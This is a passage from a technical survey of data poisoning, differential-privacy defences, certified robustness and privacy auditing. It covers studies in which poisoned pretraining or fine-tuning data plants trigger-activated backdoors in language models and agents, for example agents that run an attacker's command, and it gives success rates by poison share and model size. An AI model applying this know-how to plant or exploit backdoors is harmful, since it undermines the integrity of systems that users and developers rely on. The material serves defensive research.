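Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested more fully whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, trained the models on clean data in three further stages, and checked whether the finished agents would run an attacker's command. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. In one 4-billion-parameter model with a rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. With 2,500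 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, a single run succeeded on 1.4% of prompts.

Hu and colleagues always used 100 billion tokens, so the number and the share of poisoned documents changed together, and we can't tell which one caused the drop. In their comparison of model sizes, with 0.1% poison and a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack's success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. If larger models generally learn more from the same poison, that could offset some of the forgetting that comes with longer training.

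*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical reason why neural networks might need so little poison. As the poison fraction ρ shrinks, the trigger has to be stronger, measured by how far it displaces an input. In a linear model, cutting ρ a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. In a model with one quadratic feature aligned with the trigger, the required strength grows only as ρ^(−1/4), so a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough for the same cut. Experiments on three image datasets followed both rules closely.

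Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the fixed-number result, but it explains only part of it. The standard dataset for Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 22 times the size of the smallest model's. With the same 250 documents, the ρ^(−1/4) rule would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, yet the same kind of trigger worked at every model size. The poison fraction still matters in Seddik and Seddik's model because the clean inputs vary along the trigger's direction, so every clean example slightly counteracts what the model learns about the trigger. Clean text has much less of this effect when the trigger is a phrase that never appears in it.

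### Attacks on the whole model

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at ordinary tasks has to counteract the effect of the whole clean dataset, so the share of poisoned data matters. For example, Halder and colleagues measured power laws for perplexity, using larger poison fractions than backdoor studies typically do.

Gradual changes in a model's preferences also grow with the amount of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports how often language models preferred an answer promoted in planted online comments. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised this rate by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. The number and share of poisoned tokens rise together in this comparison too, so it can't show which of them causes the increase.

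Bouaziz and colleagues reduced an image classifier to guessing with 1% poison, which may look like an exception. Their results depended greatly on which harmful gradient the poisoned images imitated. At 1%, images designed to reverse the average gradient slowed training only slightly. The successful images imitated a gradient near the clean average but offset by a chosen multiple of the normal variation between examples. With plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, three of four runs diverged, although every poisoned image had valid pixel values.

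To maintain that 1% share, the attacker added fresh poison to every batch for 50 epochs, so the number of poisoned images grew with the length of training rather than staying small and fixed. The result also depended on the training method. With Adam, 1% poison reduced the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to about 66.3%. With 20% poison, it stayed above 61%, although one version of the attack delayed the best result from epoch 4 to epoch 34. When the attacker instead sent false gradients directly to the learner, a 1% share was enough to reduce Adam's accuracy to chance.

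## Do clipping and added noise protect the learner?

At each training step, DP-SGD uses clipping to limit how far any one example can push the weights. It also adds noise, which makes the remaining push harder to detect but leaves its average size unchanged.

### Clipping the poison gradient

If every gradient is clipped to length C, one added point can change the sum of the gradients by at most C, however extreme its input or label. In the running example, clipping to C = 1 cuts the poison gradient from 4 to 1 and leaves the clean gradients at zero. The gradient shift falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the step takes the weight to 0.999 instead of 0.996.

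The effect lasts throughout training. Each clean point has a gradient of 2(w − 1), which is too small to clip near w = 1. The gradients of the 99 clean points balance the one clipped poison gradient when 198(1 − w) = 1, so w settles at about 0.995.

| Added to the 99 clean points | Resting weight without clipping | Resting weight with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of (−1, +1) | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Ten copies | 0.82 | 0.95 |
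| Fifty copies | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| One copy of (1, −199) | −1 | 0.995 |

The point in the last row has the extreme label that made w = −1 the exact minimum earlier. With clipping, it does no more harm than a point with an ordinary label. But ten such points still contribute ten times as much to the gradient as one, so an attacker can do more harm by adding points.

Clipping also reduces the influence of honest examples that are unusual. Suppose 90 honest examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and ten others, also honest, have x = 1 and y = 3. The squared loss is lowest at w = 1.2, where the two groups have gradients of 0.4 and −3.6. Clipping to C = 1 shortens only the second group's gradients, and training settles at about w = 1.06. Clipping would have the same effect on ten poisoned examples with those values. A smaller C protects more against poison but also causes more of this distortion.

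### What the noise adds

With a noise multiplier of z, the noise on the sum of the gradients has standard deviation zC. One added point shifts that sum by at most C, so the signal-to-noise ratio d for one full-batch step is at most 1/z, regardless of C. In the running example, limiting the poison to d = 1 requires gradient noise of σ = 0.04 without clipping and 0.01 with clipping.

At either noise level, the average weight after the clipped step is still 0.999. The noise instead limits how much the distribution of trained models can change, and that limit can be turned into a guarantee against poisoning.

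### From one point to k points

Under the simplest differential privacy guarantee, with δ = 0, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An attacker who changes k examples could get the same dataset by changing them one at a time, so the k changes together multiply the probability by at most e^(kε). Privacy researchers call this property group privacy.

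Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied this argument to an attacker's goals. They give the attacker a cost, such as the distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants, and let J(D) be its average over the learner's random draws. If the cost is never negative, then for any poisoned dataset D′ that differs from D in at most k examples,

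J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D).

The proof expresses the average cost as a sum of the probabilities that the cost exceeds each possible level. Changing k examples can shrink each probability by a factor of at most e^(kε), so the average can't shrink by more than that either. To divide the average cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least (ln τ)/ε examples. Dividing it by ten takes at least 24 examples when ε = 0.1, but when ε = 8 the bound doesn't rule out doing it with one.

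The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the damage. If a cleanly trained model makes errors on 5% of test cases and ε = 0.1, changing ten examples can raise the expected error rate to at most 13.6%. With 30 changed examples, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the error rate.

DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the result further. With δ = 0, no attacker can reduce the average cost to zero. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and an initial cost at half its maximum, the corresponding bound from Ma and colleagues no longer rules out a cost of zero once 86 examples are poisoned. Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) gives a more precise bound, because a μ-GDP learner is kμ-GDP for groups of k examples. If the outcome an attacker wants occurs 5% of the time without poison, it can occur at most Φ(−1.645 + kμ) of the time with k poisoned examples. For μ = 0.5, that limit is 13% with one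 poisoned example, 64% with four and 99% with eight.

These bounds depend on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A larger dataset helps only indirectly. When the learner averages more gradients, the same noise on their sum distorts the average less, so the learner can use a smaller ε.

### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private linear models, none of which used DP-SGD. One type of learner added noise to the loss before minimising it, and the other added noise to the finished weights. The attacker knew the training data and the noise distribution, but not the actual noise drawn. The attacker chose k examples and adjusted them by gradient descent, keeping them within the permitted range.

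On 317 artificial points with ε = 0.1, changing ten examples had little effect, but the attacks grew stronger as the number of changed examples rose from 20 to 100. In a test on medical data from 310 patients, the attacker made a logistic regression favour "normal" for a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines. In another test, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records pushed a model with ε = 1 towards a high rating for a poor wine.

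None of the attacks came close to the theoretical limit. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound would let the attacker divide the cost by about 22,000. Ma and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap: the bound is based only on the privacy guarantee, not on how the particular learner works, and stronger attacks may exist.

### DP-SGD as a defence

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* tested DP-SGD in 2020, mostly with settings too weak to give meaningful privacy. The researchers first compared clean and poison gradients on pictures of clothing. When they blended coats into pictures labelled as dresses, the poison gradients were larger than the clean ones and tended to point the opposite way. When they planted a backdoor with a small white patch, the difference was large at first but faded as the network learned the patch. A defence that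 looks for unusual gradients would therefore have little to detect late in training.

Clipping did most of the useful work in their tests:

- Against randomly flipped labels, equal in number to 40% of the clean examples, clipping reduced a logistic regression's relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. Adding noise gave no further benefit.
- Against a single poisoned example aimed at one test case, clipping cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 9% on shopping records. On CIFAR-10 photographs it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost about half its accuracy.
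- When the attacker could use several poisoned examples, clipping left the success rate above 94%. It did raise the average number needed from 1.1 to 5.4.

Heavy noise reduced the success of the last attack to 7%, but the model also lost 75% of its accuracy. The noise probably stopped the model from learning much of anything, including the poison. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to noise stopping the poison gradients from pointing the same way, but independent noise leaves the average direction of those gradients unchanged.

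Clipping failed against one attack, which added 4,320 poisoned pictures made up of only three different images, one of them repeated 3,970 times. The model lost 17.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 21.7% with clipping to a length of 2. The researchers call this poison unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would catch it. Still, it shows that clipping cannot stop an attack in which thousands of gradients of the permitted length all point in the same few directions.

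In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a much larger model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of 67,349 short texts. Some texts contained the trigger "cf" and had the attacker's label. The table shows how often the model assigned test texts containing the trigger to the attacker's class.

| Poisoned texts | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
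| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on clean texts was 95.8% without private training. Private training reduced it by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1. With 67 poisoned texts, ε = 8 gave nearly the same protection as ε = 1 with about a quarter of the accuracy loss.

This pattern resembles the group-privacy bound only qualitatively, although Waheed and colleagues write that it follows the bound. If the trigger works 2% of the time without poison and ε = 1, the bound on its success rate exceeds 100% at four poisoned texts, whereas the measured protection was still almost complete at 67. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee most of the protection DP-SGD gave in this experiment, which tested one fixed attack. An attacker who designed the poison with clipping in mind might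 need fewer texts.

Other defences can reduce accuracy less when they suit the attack. In the same experiments, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context kept the attack's success rate at about 8% or less at every poison level and lowered accuracy by about two points. It worked because "cf" is not a normal word. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) reports that private training stopped its attack on an image classifier but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Compressing the training images as JPEG files cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 0.07% and lowered accuracy from 92% to 84%.

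The earlier studies that Waheed and colleagues review disagree on whether private training helps at all against poisoning. One found that private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because private training and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records. Another attributed the protection to clipping alone and found it only at privacy budgets too loose to certify anything.

### Enclosing every reachable model

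A learner can also try to prove that no permitted attack would change a given prediction. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this with Abstract Gradient Training, the range-tracking method described earlier. At each step, the algorithm assumes the attacker controls the n examples that could do the most harm, then widens or shifts each weight's range to include every possible update.

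If the model gives the same answer for all weights in the final ranges, no attack within the limits can change that answer. The method requires clipping when the attacker can insert arbitrary points, because otherwise a single point could make the ranges infinitely wide.

The running example shows why these ranges tend to be too wide. The attacker controls one arbitrary point among 100, with C = 1, and training starts at w = 1. After one step, the weight lies between 0.999 and 1.001. In the next step, the clean gradients pull low weights up and high weights down, which should narrow the range. But the algorithm bounds the gradient separately from the weight, so it allows for the lowest weight receiving the highest weight's gradient, which widens the range. After ten steps, the range extends 0.026 to either side of 1, although no attack can move the weight by more than 0.0045. By step 31,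 the range includes zero, so the learner can't certify even the sign of a prediction, although no attack can move the weight by more than 0.0051, however long training lasts.

Useful guarantees therefore often need large batches and few passes through the data. In a test on retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a network with batches of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until the attacker could falsify about 600 labels per batch. The limit n applies to each batch, so the guarantee allows the attacker to corrupt far more than n examples in total. Calculating the guarantee usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

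The method never beat an older defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, on handwritten digits with flipped labels. That defence splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. One poisoned example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class leads by 201 votes, 100 poisoned examples cannot overturn the result. In this comparison, the defence required training 3,000 models, each on a small share of the data.

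Newer work tightens the ranges. In their 2025 framework, Sosnin and colleagues replaced simple range arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues wrote the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the worst possible attack and proves that no other attack does more harm. So far they have done this only for small linear models. The proof also holds for only one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so a learner who reshuffles the examples needs a new proof.

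A dataset's exact robustness to poisoning is likely to remain hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only change labels and wants to alter the classification of one test point. It proves that finding a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, and computes upper and lower bounds instead.

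### Certificates from the noise

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives robustness certificates from the randomness in DP-SGD. The learner trains many models on the same data with different random draws and takes the most common prediction. A privacy analysis bounds how far adding or removing R examples could reduce that prediction's share of the vote.

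The analysis treats all R changes together, which is more precise than multiplying the guarantee for one change. If each example enters a batch with probability q, the number of poisoned examples in the batch is binomial. Each one shifts the sum by at most C, so the worst case is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible number of poisoned examples. The paper also reports that an earlier analysis of this kind did not account for the larger shift that R examples can cause.

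When noise is large relative to q, the mixture is close to a single Gaussian, so a rough certificate is easy to calculate. Over T steps, R added points have a combined signal-to-noise ratio of about Rq√T/z. With two classes, the majority prediction stays the same as long as this ratio is below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of models that agree on it. For q = 0.01, T = 800 and z = 4, a very strict privacy level (μ = 0.07), a prediction shared by 90% of the models does not change with up to 18 added points. At μ = 1, the certificate would cover only one added point.

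The paper tests its certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and extends them to attackers who also alter the test image. It acknowledges that the method requires training many models and doing a separate calculation for each combination of additions and removals, and that private training reduces accuracy.

### When honest gradients barely agree

In the running example, clipping works well partly because there is only one weight. All 99 clean gradients lie along the same line, so together they outweigh a few poisoned ones. With many weights, clean gradients can point in almost unrelated directions.

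Hoang studied what this does to two robust ways of combining gradients. One is the average of clipped gradients. The other is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Suppose there are H honest examples, P poisoned ones and D weights, and the honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. In linear and logistic regression, each gradient lies along its example's input, so most honest gradients are nearly perpendicular to the direction that would improve the model. Hoang proves that the expected clipped gradient of an honest example has length at most 12C/√D. The poisoned gradients can all have length C and point the same way, so they can cancel the honest ones if

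PC ≥ H × 12C/√D, or D ≥ 144H²/P².

The theorem requires D ≥ 169H²/P², which includes an allowance for chance variation. When D is above that size, an attacker can, with high probability, make any chosen set of weights a point where training stops. The poison used against the geometric median can look like ordinary data. In linear regression, for example, the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels them with the target model's predictions.

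With one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million weights, and Hoang concludes that larger linear models trained on web data are highly insecure. This threshold is hard to apply in practice because the theorem also requires at least 6,272 D ln D honest examples, or about 150 billion for a model of that size, and assumes that inputs point equally in all directions, which real inputs don't. The proof also does not cover deep networks. The reasoning applies more generally than the exact threshold, since adding features makes a model more expressive but also gives an attacker more directions to exploit. Hoang's experiments on artificial data, handwritten digits and clothing images support this.

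### Does randomness itself help?

Randomness matters more in a result from learning theory. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the training data and one test example, then alters a fraction η of the training data to make the learner fail on that example. The paper studies the "agnostic" case, in which there may be no available rule that fits the data perfectly. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can drive any deterministic learner's error close to 100% in this case, even when η is small.

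The simplest example is a learner who sees a series of coin tosses and has to predict one more. Suppose the coin is fair, there are 10,000 tosses and the attacker may alter 100 of them. No learner can be wrong less than half the time on average, but a deterministic learner who predicts the majority result is wrong about 98% of the time. The number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so the attacker can nearly always make the majority differ from the toss being predicted.

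Suppose the learner now picks 101 of the tosses at random and predicts their majority. The attacker can raise the share of wrong results from 50% to 51%, but this raises the chance of a wrong majority in the sample only to about 58%. Random sampling makes the probabilities of the two answers change gradually, instead of the prediction switching suddenly from one to the other.

For general problems, Chornomaz and colleagues use the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, which chooses a rule at random with probability proportional to exp(−t × the rule's error rate on the training data). Altering a fraction η of the data changes each error rate by at most η, so it changes the probability of choosing any rule by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A small t makes the choice stable but means bad rules are chosen too often. For m possible rules, t = √((ln m)/η) balances the error from altered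 data against the error from choosing bad rules, and both are then of order √(η ln m).

For infinite sets of rules, they replace ln m with the VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The extra error is then of order √(Vη), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no learner can do substantially better. If some rule fits the data perfectly, deterministic learners can already achieve an error of order Vη.

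This is consistent with the certificates for deterministic defences such as majority voting, because those certificates apply to individual predictions with a large enough margin and the fair coin has no margin.

Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert a randomized learner into one that does just as well when the attacker sees its random bits before altering the data. The new learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and answers "1" if r is below the probability that the original learner would answer "1". Poisoning can change the answer only if r falls between this probability's values for clean and poisoned data. The attacker can't choose r, so this rarely happens when the two values are close.

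The √(Vη) guarantee does not carry over to DP-SGD. The theorem concerns a random choice among finished rules, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients during training. The two are related, because training with constant, equal noise in every direction can eventually sample weights with probability proportional to an exponential of the negative loss. But DP-SGD clips its gradients, usually stops long before it reaches such a distribution, and minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors.

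## How do auditors use planted examples to measure the noise?

An added example is easy to notice in a noisy step if its gradient shift is large compared with the noise. Auditors can therefore work out how much noise the learner actually added by planting an example whose gradient shift they know and measuring how easily they can notice it.

In the running example, the attacker's point shifts the gradient by 0.04, so noise of σ = 0.1 should give d = 0.4. If an auditor measures d = 2, σ is only 0.04/2 = 0.02, a fifth of the promised value. A coding error or a wrong setting can weaken the noise like this without leaving visible signs in the finished model. The point that most distorts the noisy step has the largest d, so it is also the most sensitive probe.

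### From guesses to a lower bound

A basic audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a dataset and a canary.
2. The learner's software trains many models, half of them with the canary in the data and half without it.
3. The auditor gives each model a score, such as its loss on the canary or how far its weights moved in the canary's direction.
4. The auditor guesses that the canary was present whenever the score passes a threshold.
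5. The auditor counts the false alarms and misses and converts them into a lower bound on ε.

The conversion rearranges the limit that an (ε, δ) guarantee puts on the power of any test. With false-alarm rate a and miss rate b,

ε ≥ ln((1 − b − δ)/a).

A limited number of models gives only rough estimates of a and b, so the auditor first replaces both with upper confidence limits (usually Clopper-Pearson).

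Suppose the learner in the running example is meant to use σ = 0.1, which guarantees ε = 1.77 at δ = 0.00001, but a bug reduces σ to 0.02. The auditor runs the step 200 times with the canary and 200 times without it, and raises the alarm when the weight falls below 0.9967, a threshold fixed in advance using other runs. On average this gives 10 false alarms and 72 misses. The upper limits on the two rates are 9.0% and 43.1%, so ε is at least 1.84. This is just above the guaranteed 1.77, which is enough to expose the bug, although the true ε is about 10.

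This conversion needs a great many models when ε is large. Even an auditor who guesses right for all 400 models can certify only ε = 4.0, and certifying ε = 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind. Many auditors therefore assume that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, set out the formula,

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b),

and then convert μ into ε. The same 400 runs now give μ ≥ 1.5 and ε ≥ 7.1, because the Gaussian curve fills in the results of much stricter tests that the auditor never ran.

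The shortcut is valid here because a single noisy step on the full dataset is exactly Gaussian. It can fail when the learner samples batches or releases only the final model. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, prove this with a step that includes the canary half the time. When included, the canary shifts the result by one standard deviation of the noise. No single μ fits that step, since a test with 50% false alarms implies μ = 0.44 and one with 0.1% implies μ = 0.75.

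A lower bound can prove that a learner leaks too much, but a low result doesn't prove that the learner is safe. The auditor may have chosen a poor canary or trained too few models.

### From poisoning attacks to near-tight audits

According to Pradhan and colleagues, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) were the first to measure leakage from DP-SGD. The leakage they measured was far below the theoretical limit, so either the theory overestimated the leakage or the attacks were too weak to reveal all of it. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used data poisoning to make stronger attacks for auditing. Their canary, ClipBKD, lies along the direction in which the training data vary least, which helps its effect survive clipping.

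Nasr and colleagues (2021) then tested progressively more powerful auditors. When the auditor could choose the whole dataset, the measured leakage reached the theoretical limit. In 2023 a second team led by Nasr came close to the limit on ordinary datasets by comparing each noisy update with the canary's gradient and fitting a Gaussian model to the results. When the auditor sees every update, this method needs two training runs instead of thousands. According to Modi and colleagues, the best audits of DP-SGD now certify an ε within about 30% of the theoretical value, so the worst-case analysis has little slack when the auditor has enough power.

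### Gradients and real inputs

An auditor's power depends on whether they can set the canary's gradient directly or have to plant a real input, such as an image. It also depends on whether they see every step or only the final model. An auditor who sees only the final model misses much of the evidence, as the running example showed.

A gradient canary usually has length C, the most that clipping allows, and points along a single weight. Its length stays the same every time the learner draws it, whereas an input canary's gradient changes with the weights and often shrinks as the model learns to fit the input. The privacy guarantee covers both kinds because its proof requires only that no clipped gradient be longer than C.

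Pradhan and colleagues used both kinds to audit replaced examples. Most privacy software computes ε for adding or removing one person's record. That is the wrong comparison when a person is already known to be in the data and the secret is one of their attributes, such as a label. Adding a record shifts the clipped sum by at most C, but replacing one can shift it by 2C if the old and new gradients point in opposite directions. For one full-batch step with noise multiplier z = 2, this larger shift raises μ from 0.5 to 1 and ε at δ = 0.00001 from 2.0 to 4.4.

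The strongest audit assumed a dataset in which every other example has a zero gradient, and used 25,000 runs. The measured ε exceeded the limit for adding or removing a record and closely followed the limit for replacing one. For a more realistic test, the auditors fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 2,500 models per audit. The gradient canary acted on the weight that otherwise changed least during training, and the measured ε was again close to the limit for replacement.

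Input canaries also exceeded the add-or-remove limit when the learner sampled each example often, but they became weaker late in training and at low sampling rates. When the researchers trained a network from scratch on shopping records, no input canary exceeded the limit. DP-SGD worked as designed in all these tests, but a learner would be wrong to quote the smaller ε as protection for a person's attributes.

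### Auditing in a single run

Training thousands of models, as Pradhan and colleagues did, takes too much compute for large networks. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed how to audit with one training run by planting many canaries. The auditor randomly includes or leaves out each canary, trains the model, and then guesses which ones were included, skipping the doubtful cases. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε limits the chance that a guess is right to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. Too many right guesses therefore contradict the guarantee. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) tightened the method by using the whole trade-off curve and asking the auditor which canary of a pair was in the data.

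Reducing each canary to a right or wrong guess discards information. At 95% confidence, 5,000 guesses that were all right would certify only ε = 7.4 by the first method. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores themselves. Their auditor sees every noisy gradient, measures its component along the canary's direction, adds these components up over T steps and divides by √T. If q is the chance that a canary enters a batch, the score has approximately these distributions:

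- without the canary, N(0, z²C²);
- with the canary, N(√T qC, z²C² + q(1 − q)C²).

The auditor estimates both means and variances from the canaries, allows for uncertainty in all four, and calculates the smallest ε consistent with them.

Their main experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 steps with q = 0.082, C = 1 and z = 2.62. A planted canary raises the mean score from 0 to 4.1, so d is about 1.56. The Gaussian approximation is well justified here because each canary enters about 205 batches over the run, even though a single batch rarely contains it, and the added noise smooths out the remaining irregularity. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the approximation changes the relevant probabilities by about 0.00000002, far less than δ = 0.00001.

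They then modelled three errors on documented failures and added them to the software. The learner's claimed ε was 8 throughout, and each audit used 5,000 canaries.

| Implementation | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Training steps doubled, noise unchanged | 12.1 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
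| Sampling rate twice the stated one | 18.9 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 22.0 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |

An audit detects an error only if its lower bound exceeds the claimed value of 8. The Gaussian audit detected all three errors, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues detected two, and the original one-run method detected none.

The older methods are weaker partly because they hold for any distribution of scores. The Gaussian audit depends on its Gaussian model of the scores, and a few thousand scores are too few to check directly whether that model holds for events as rare as one in 100,000. All three errors in the table change the mean or spread of the scores but leave them roughly Gaussian. A bug that removed the noise from a few steps might change the scores very little, so this audit could miss it.

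### Better canaries for images and text

Auditors who can plant only real inputs and see only the final model get much lower numbers. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to raise them by designing better canary images. A good canary should have a much lower loss if the model trained on it than if it did not. The researchers split 1,000 canaries randomly into two halves, trained a small network without privacy protection on one half plus the ordinary data, and compared the losses on the two halves. They then traced back through the whole training run to calculate how each pixel had affected the difference. They adjusted the pixels to widen the gap and repeated the process with new splits and new starting weights.

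The optimised images also worked on a larger network trained with DP-SGD. At a theoretical ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, the audit of Mahloujifar and colleagues certified an ε of at least 0.73 with these canaries, 0.41 with random training images and 0.23 with mislabelled ones. For a network pretrained on public data, the figures were 1.21, 0.69 and 0.63. At a theoretical ε of 1, the optimised canaries had no consistent advantage. Even the best results are far below 8, and these experiments can't show how much of the gap arises because the training is more private than the theory guarantees and how much because one-run audits are weak.

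In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own canaries. They asked Google's Gemma 3 for plausible internal emails from an energy company around 2000, using a high sampling temperature to make unlikely words more common. The results still look something like emails but are unusual enough to stand out. They planted 3,000 of these canaries among real emails from the company Enron, held out another 3,000, and fine-tuned the model. They scored each canary by how much its log probability rose during fine-tuning.

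These canaries were easier to detect than real emails, filled-in templates or random tokens. When fine-tuning changed few weights, the most detectable canaries were close to the model's usual output, because the model had too little capacity to memorise stranger text. Higher temperatures worked better when more weights could change. Auditors testing whether a text had been in the data did best with the strangest canaries, while those testing whether the model could complete a text from its opening did best with more ordinary ones.

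Mitchell and colleagues also tested DP-SGD with almost no noise, at a multiplier of 1/256. The theoretical bound was about μ = 13,000, which is too loose to guarantee any privacy. With each canary planted once, only the high-temperature canaries gave an estimate above μ = 1.35, the level at which an auditor catches 75% of planted canaries with a 25% false-alarm rate. An audit using any of the older canaries would have made this setting look acceptable. The researchers call a clean audit necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods.

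### A filter that removes the canary

Audits can also mislead if the learner defeats the usual canaries, as Modi and colleagues did deliberately. After each pass through the data, their version of DP-SGD scores every example, usually by the largest single entry in its gradient, and permanently drops the highest-scoring examples in each class. In their experiments it dropped five examples per class per pass, which over 100 passes removed 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

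They prove that the filter leaves the theoretical ε unchanged. Each score depends only on the example itself and the current model, which is already private. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores 5, 3, 2 and 1, and another has the same examples plus one with score 4. Dropping the top two leaves 2 and 1 in the first dataset and 3, 2 and 1 in the second, so the two still differ by one example, and the privacy analysis of the next step still applies. This argument would fail if scores were based on the average or covariance of the data, because one added example could change every other score. The proof also requires a training method that treats all examples alike, regardless of their order.

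The main tests used real inputs and only the final model from each training run. They covered 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. The theoretical ε was 10 in every row of the table.

| Canary | Measured ε without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| ClipBKD, MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image, MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| ClipBKD, CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
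| 500 mislabelled images at once, CIFAR-10 | 3.54 | 2.67 |

The last row measures the leak from a whole group, so its values are not comparable with those in the other rows, but it shows that the filter has trouble with many canaries at once. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points or less in 24 of 25 settings and by 4.6 points in the remaining setting.

The researchers also tried to optimise an image to evade the filter. This delayed its removal from about the sixth pass to the seventeenth at best, still long before training ended. It also made the image a weaker canary than the original.

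Gradient canaries broke the filter. In one attack, 500 canaries had gradients of length 1 and another 600 had gradients of length 5/6 in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled. The filter removed the first group and left the second uncancelled, and the measured group ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26. That is about the highest value an audit with 400 models can measure, so the auditor was almost certainly right every time. Attempts to build the same attack from real inputs failed because the researchers could not control the gradients' lengths throughout training.

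The measured values in the table are also less reliable than they look, because they depend on the Gaussian assumption and on choosing the best threshold from the same models used to test it. Modi and colleagues point out that neither practice is formally valid in this setting, though both are common. When they chose the threshold on half of the models, tested it on the other half and dropped the Gaussian assumption, the measured ε for the blank MNIST image was only 0.18 without the filter. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure gave zero for a small network with or without the filter. The best formal evidence comes from a larger MNIST test with 1,000 models, where the measured ε was zero with the filter and between 0.13 and 1.16 without it, depending on how many models they set aside.

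So the filter clearly weakens the known input canaries, but the experiments don't establish that the true ε is near zero. They also don't show a mistake in the worst-case Gaussian bound, which covers any gradient of length C and an observer who sees every step. Most of the gap between 10 and the measured values could come from restricting the auditor to real inputs and the final model, and some could come from tests that are still too weak. Modi and colleagues say their measure is not a formal security guarantee and expect it to change as auditors invent new tests.

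The filter also removes unusual honest data. In a version of MNIST where 0.5% of the digits in each class had the less common colour, it removed all of those digits. When the share was 25%, it removed about 4% of them.

### BadGD's recipe in practice

Wang and Cheng propose choosing canaries that maximise the gradient shift relative to the noise. Their recipe and privacy bound contain errors, but the principle is right for one unclipped step. Clipping makes it much less useful for choosing between canaries. With C = 1 in the running example, the point (−1, +1) has a gradient of 4 and the point (−0.5, +1) has a gradient of 1.5, but clipping shortens both to 1, so both give the same d.

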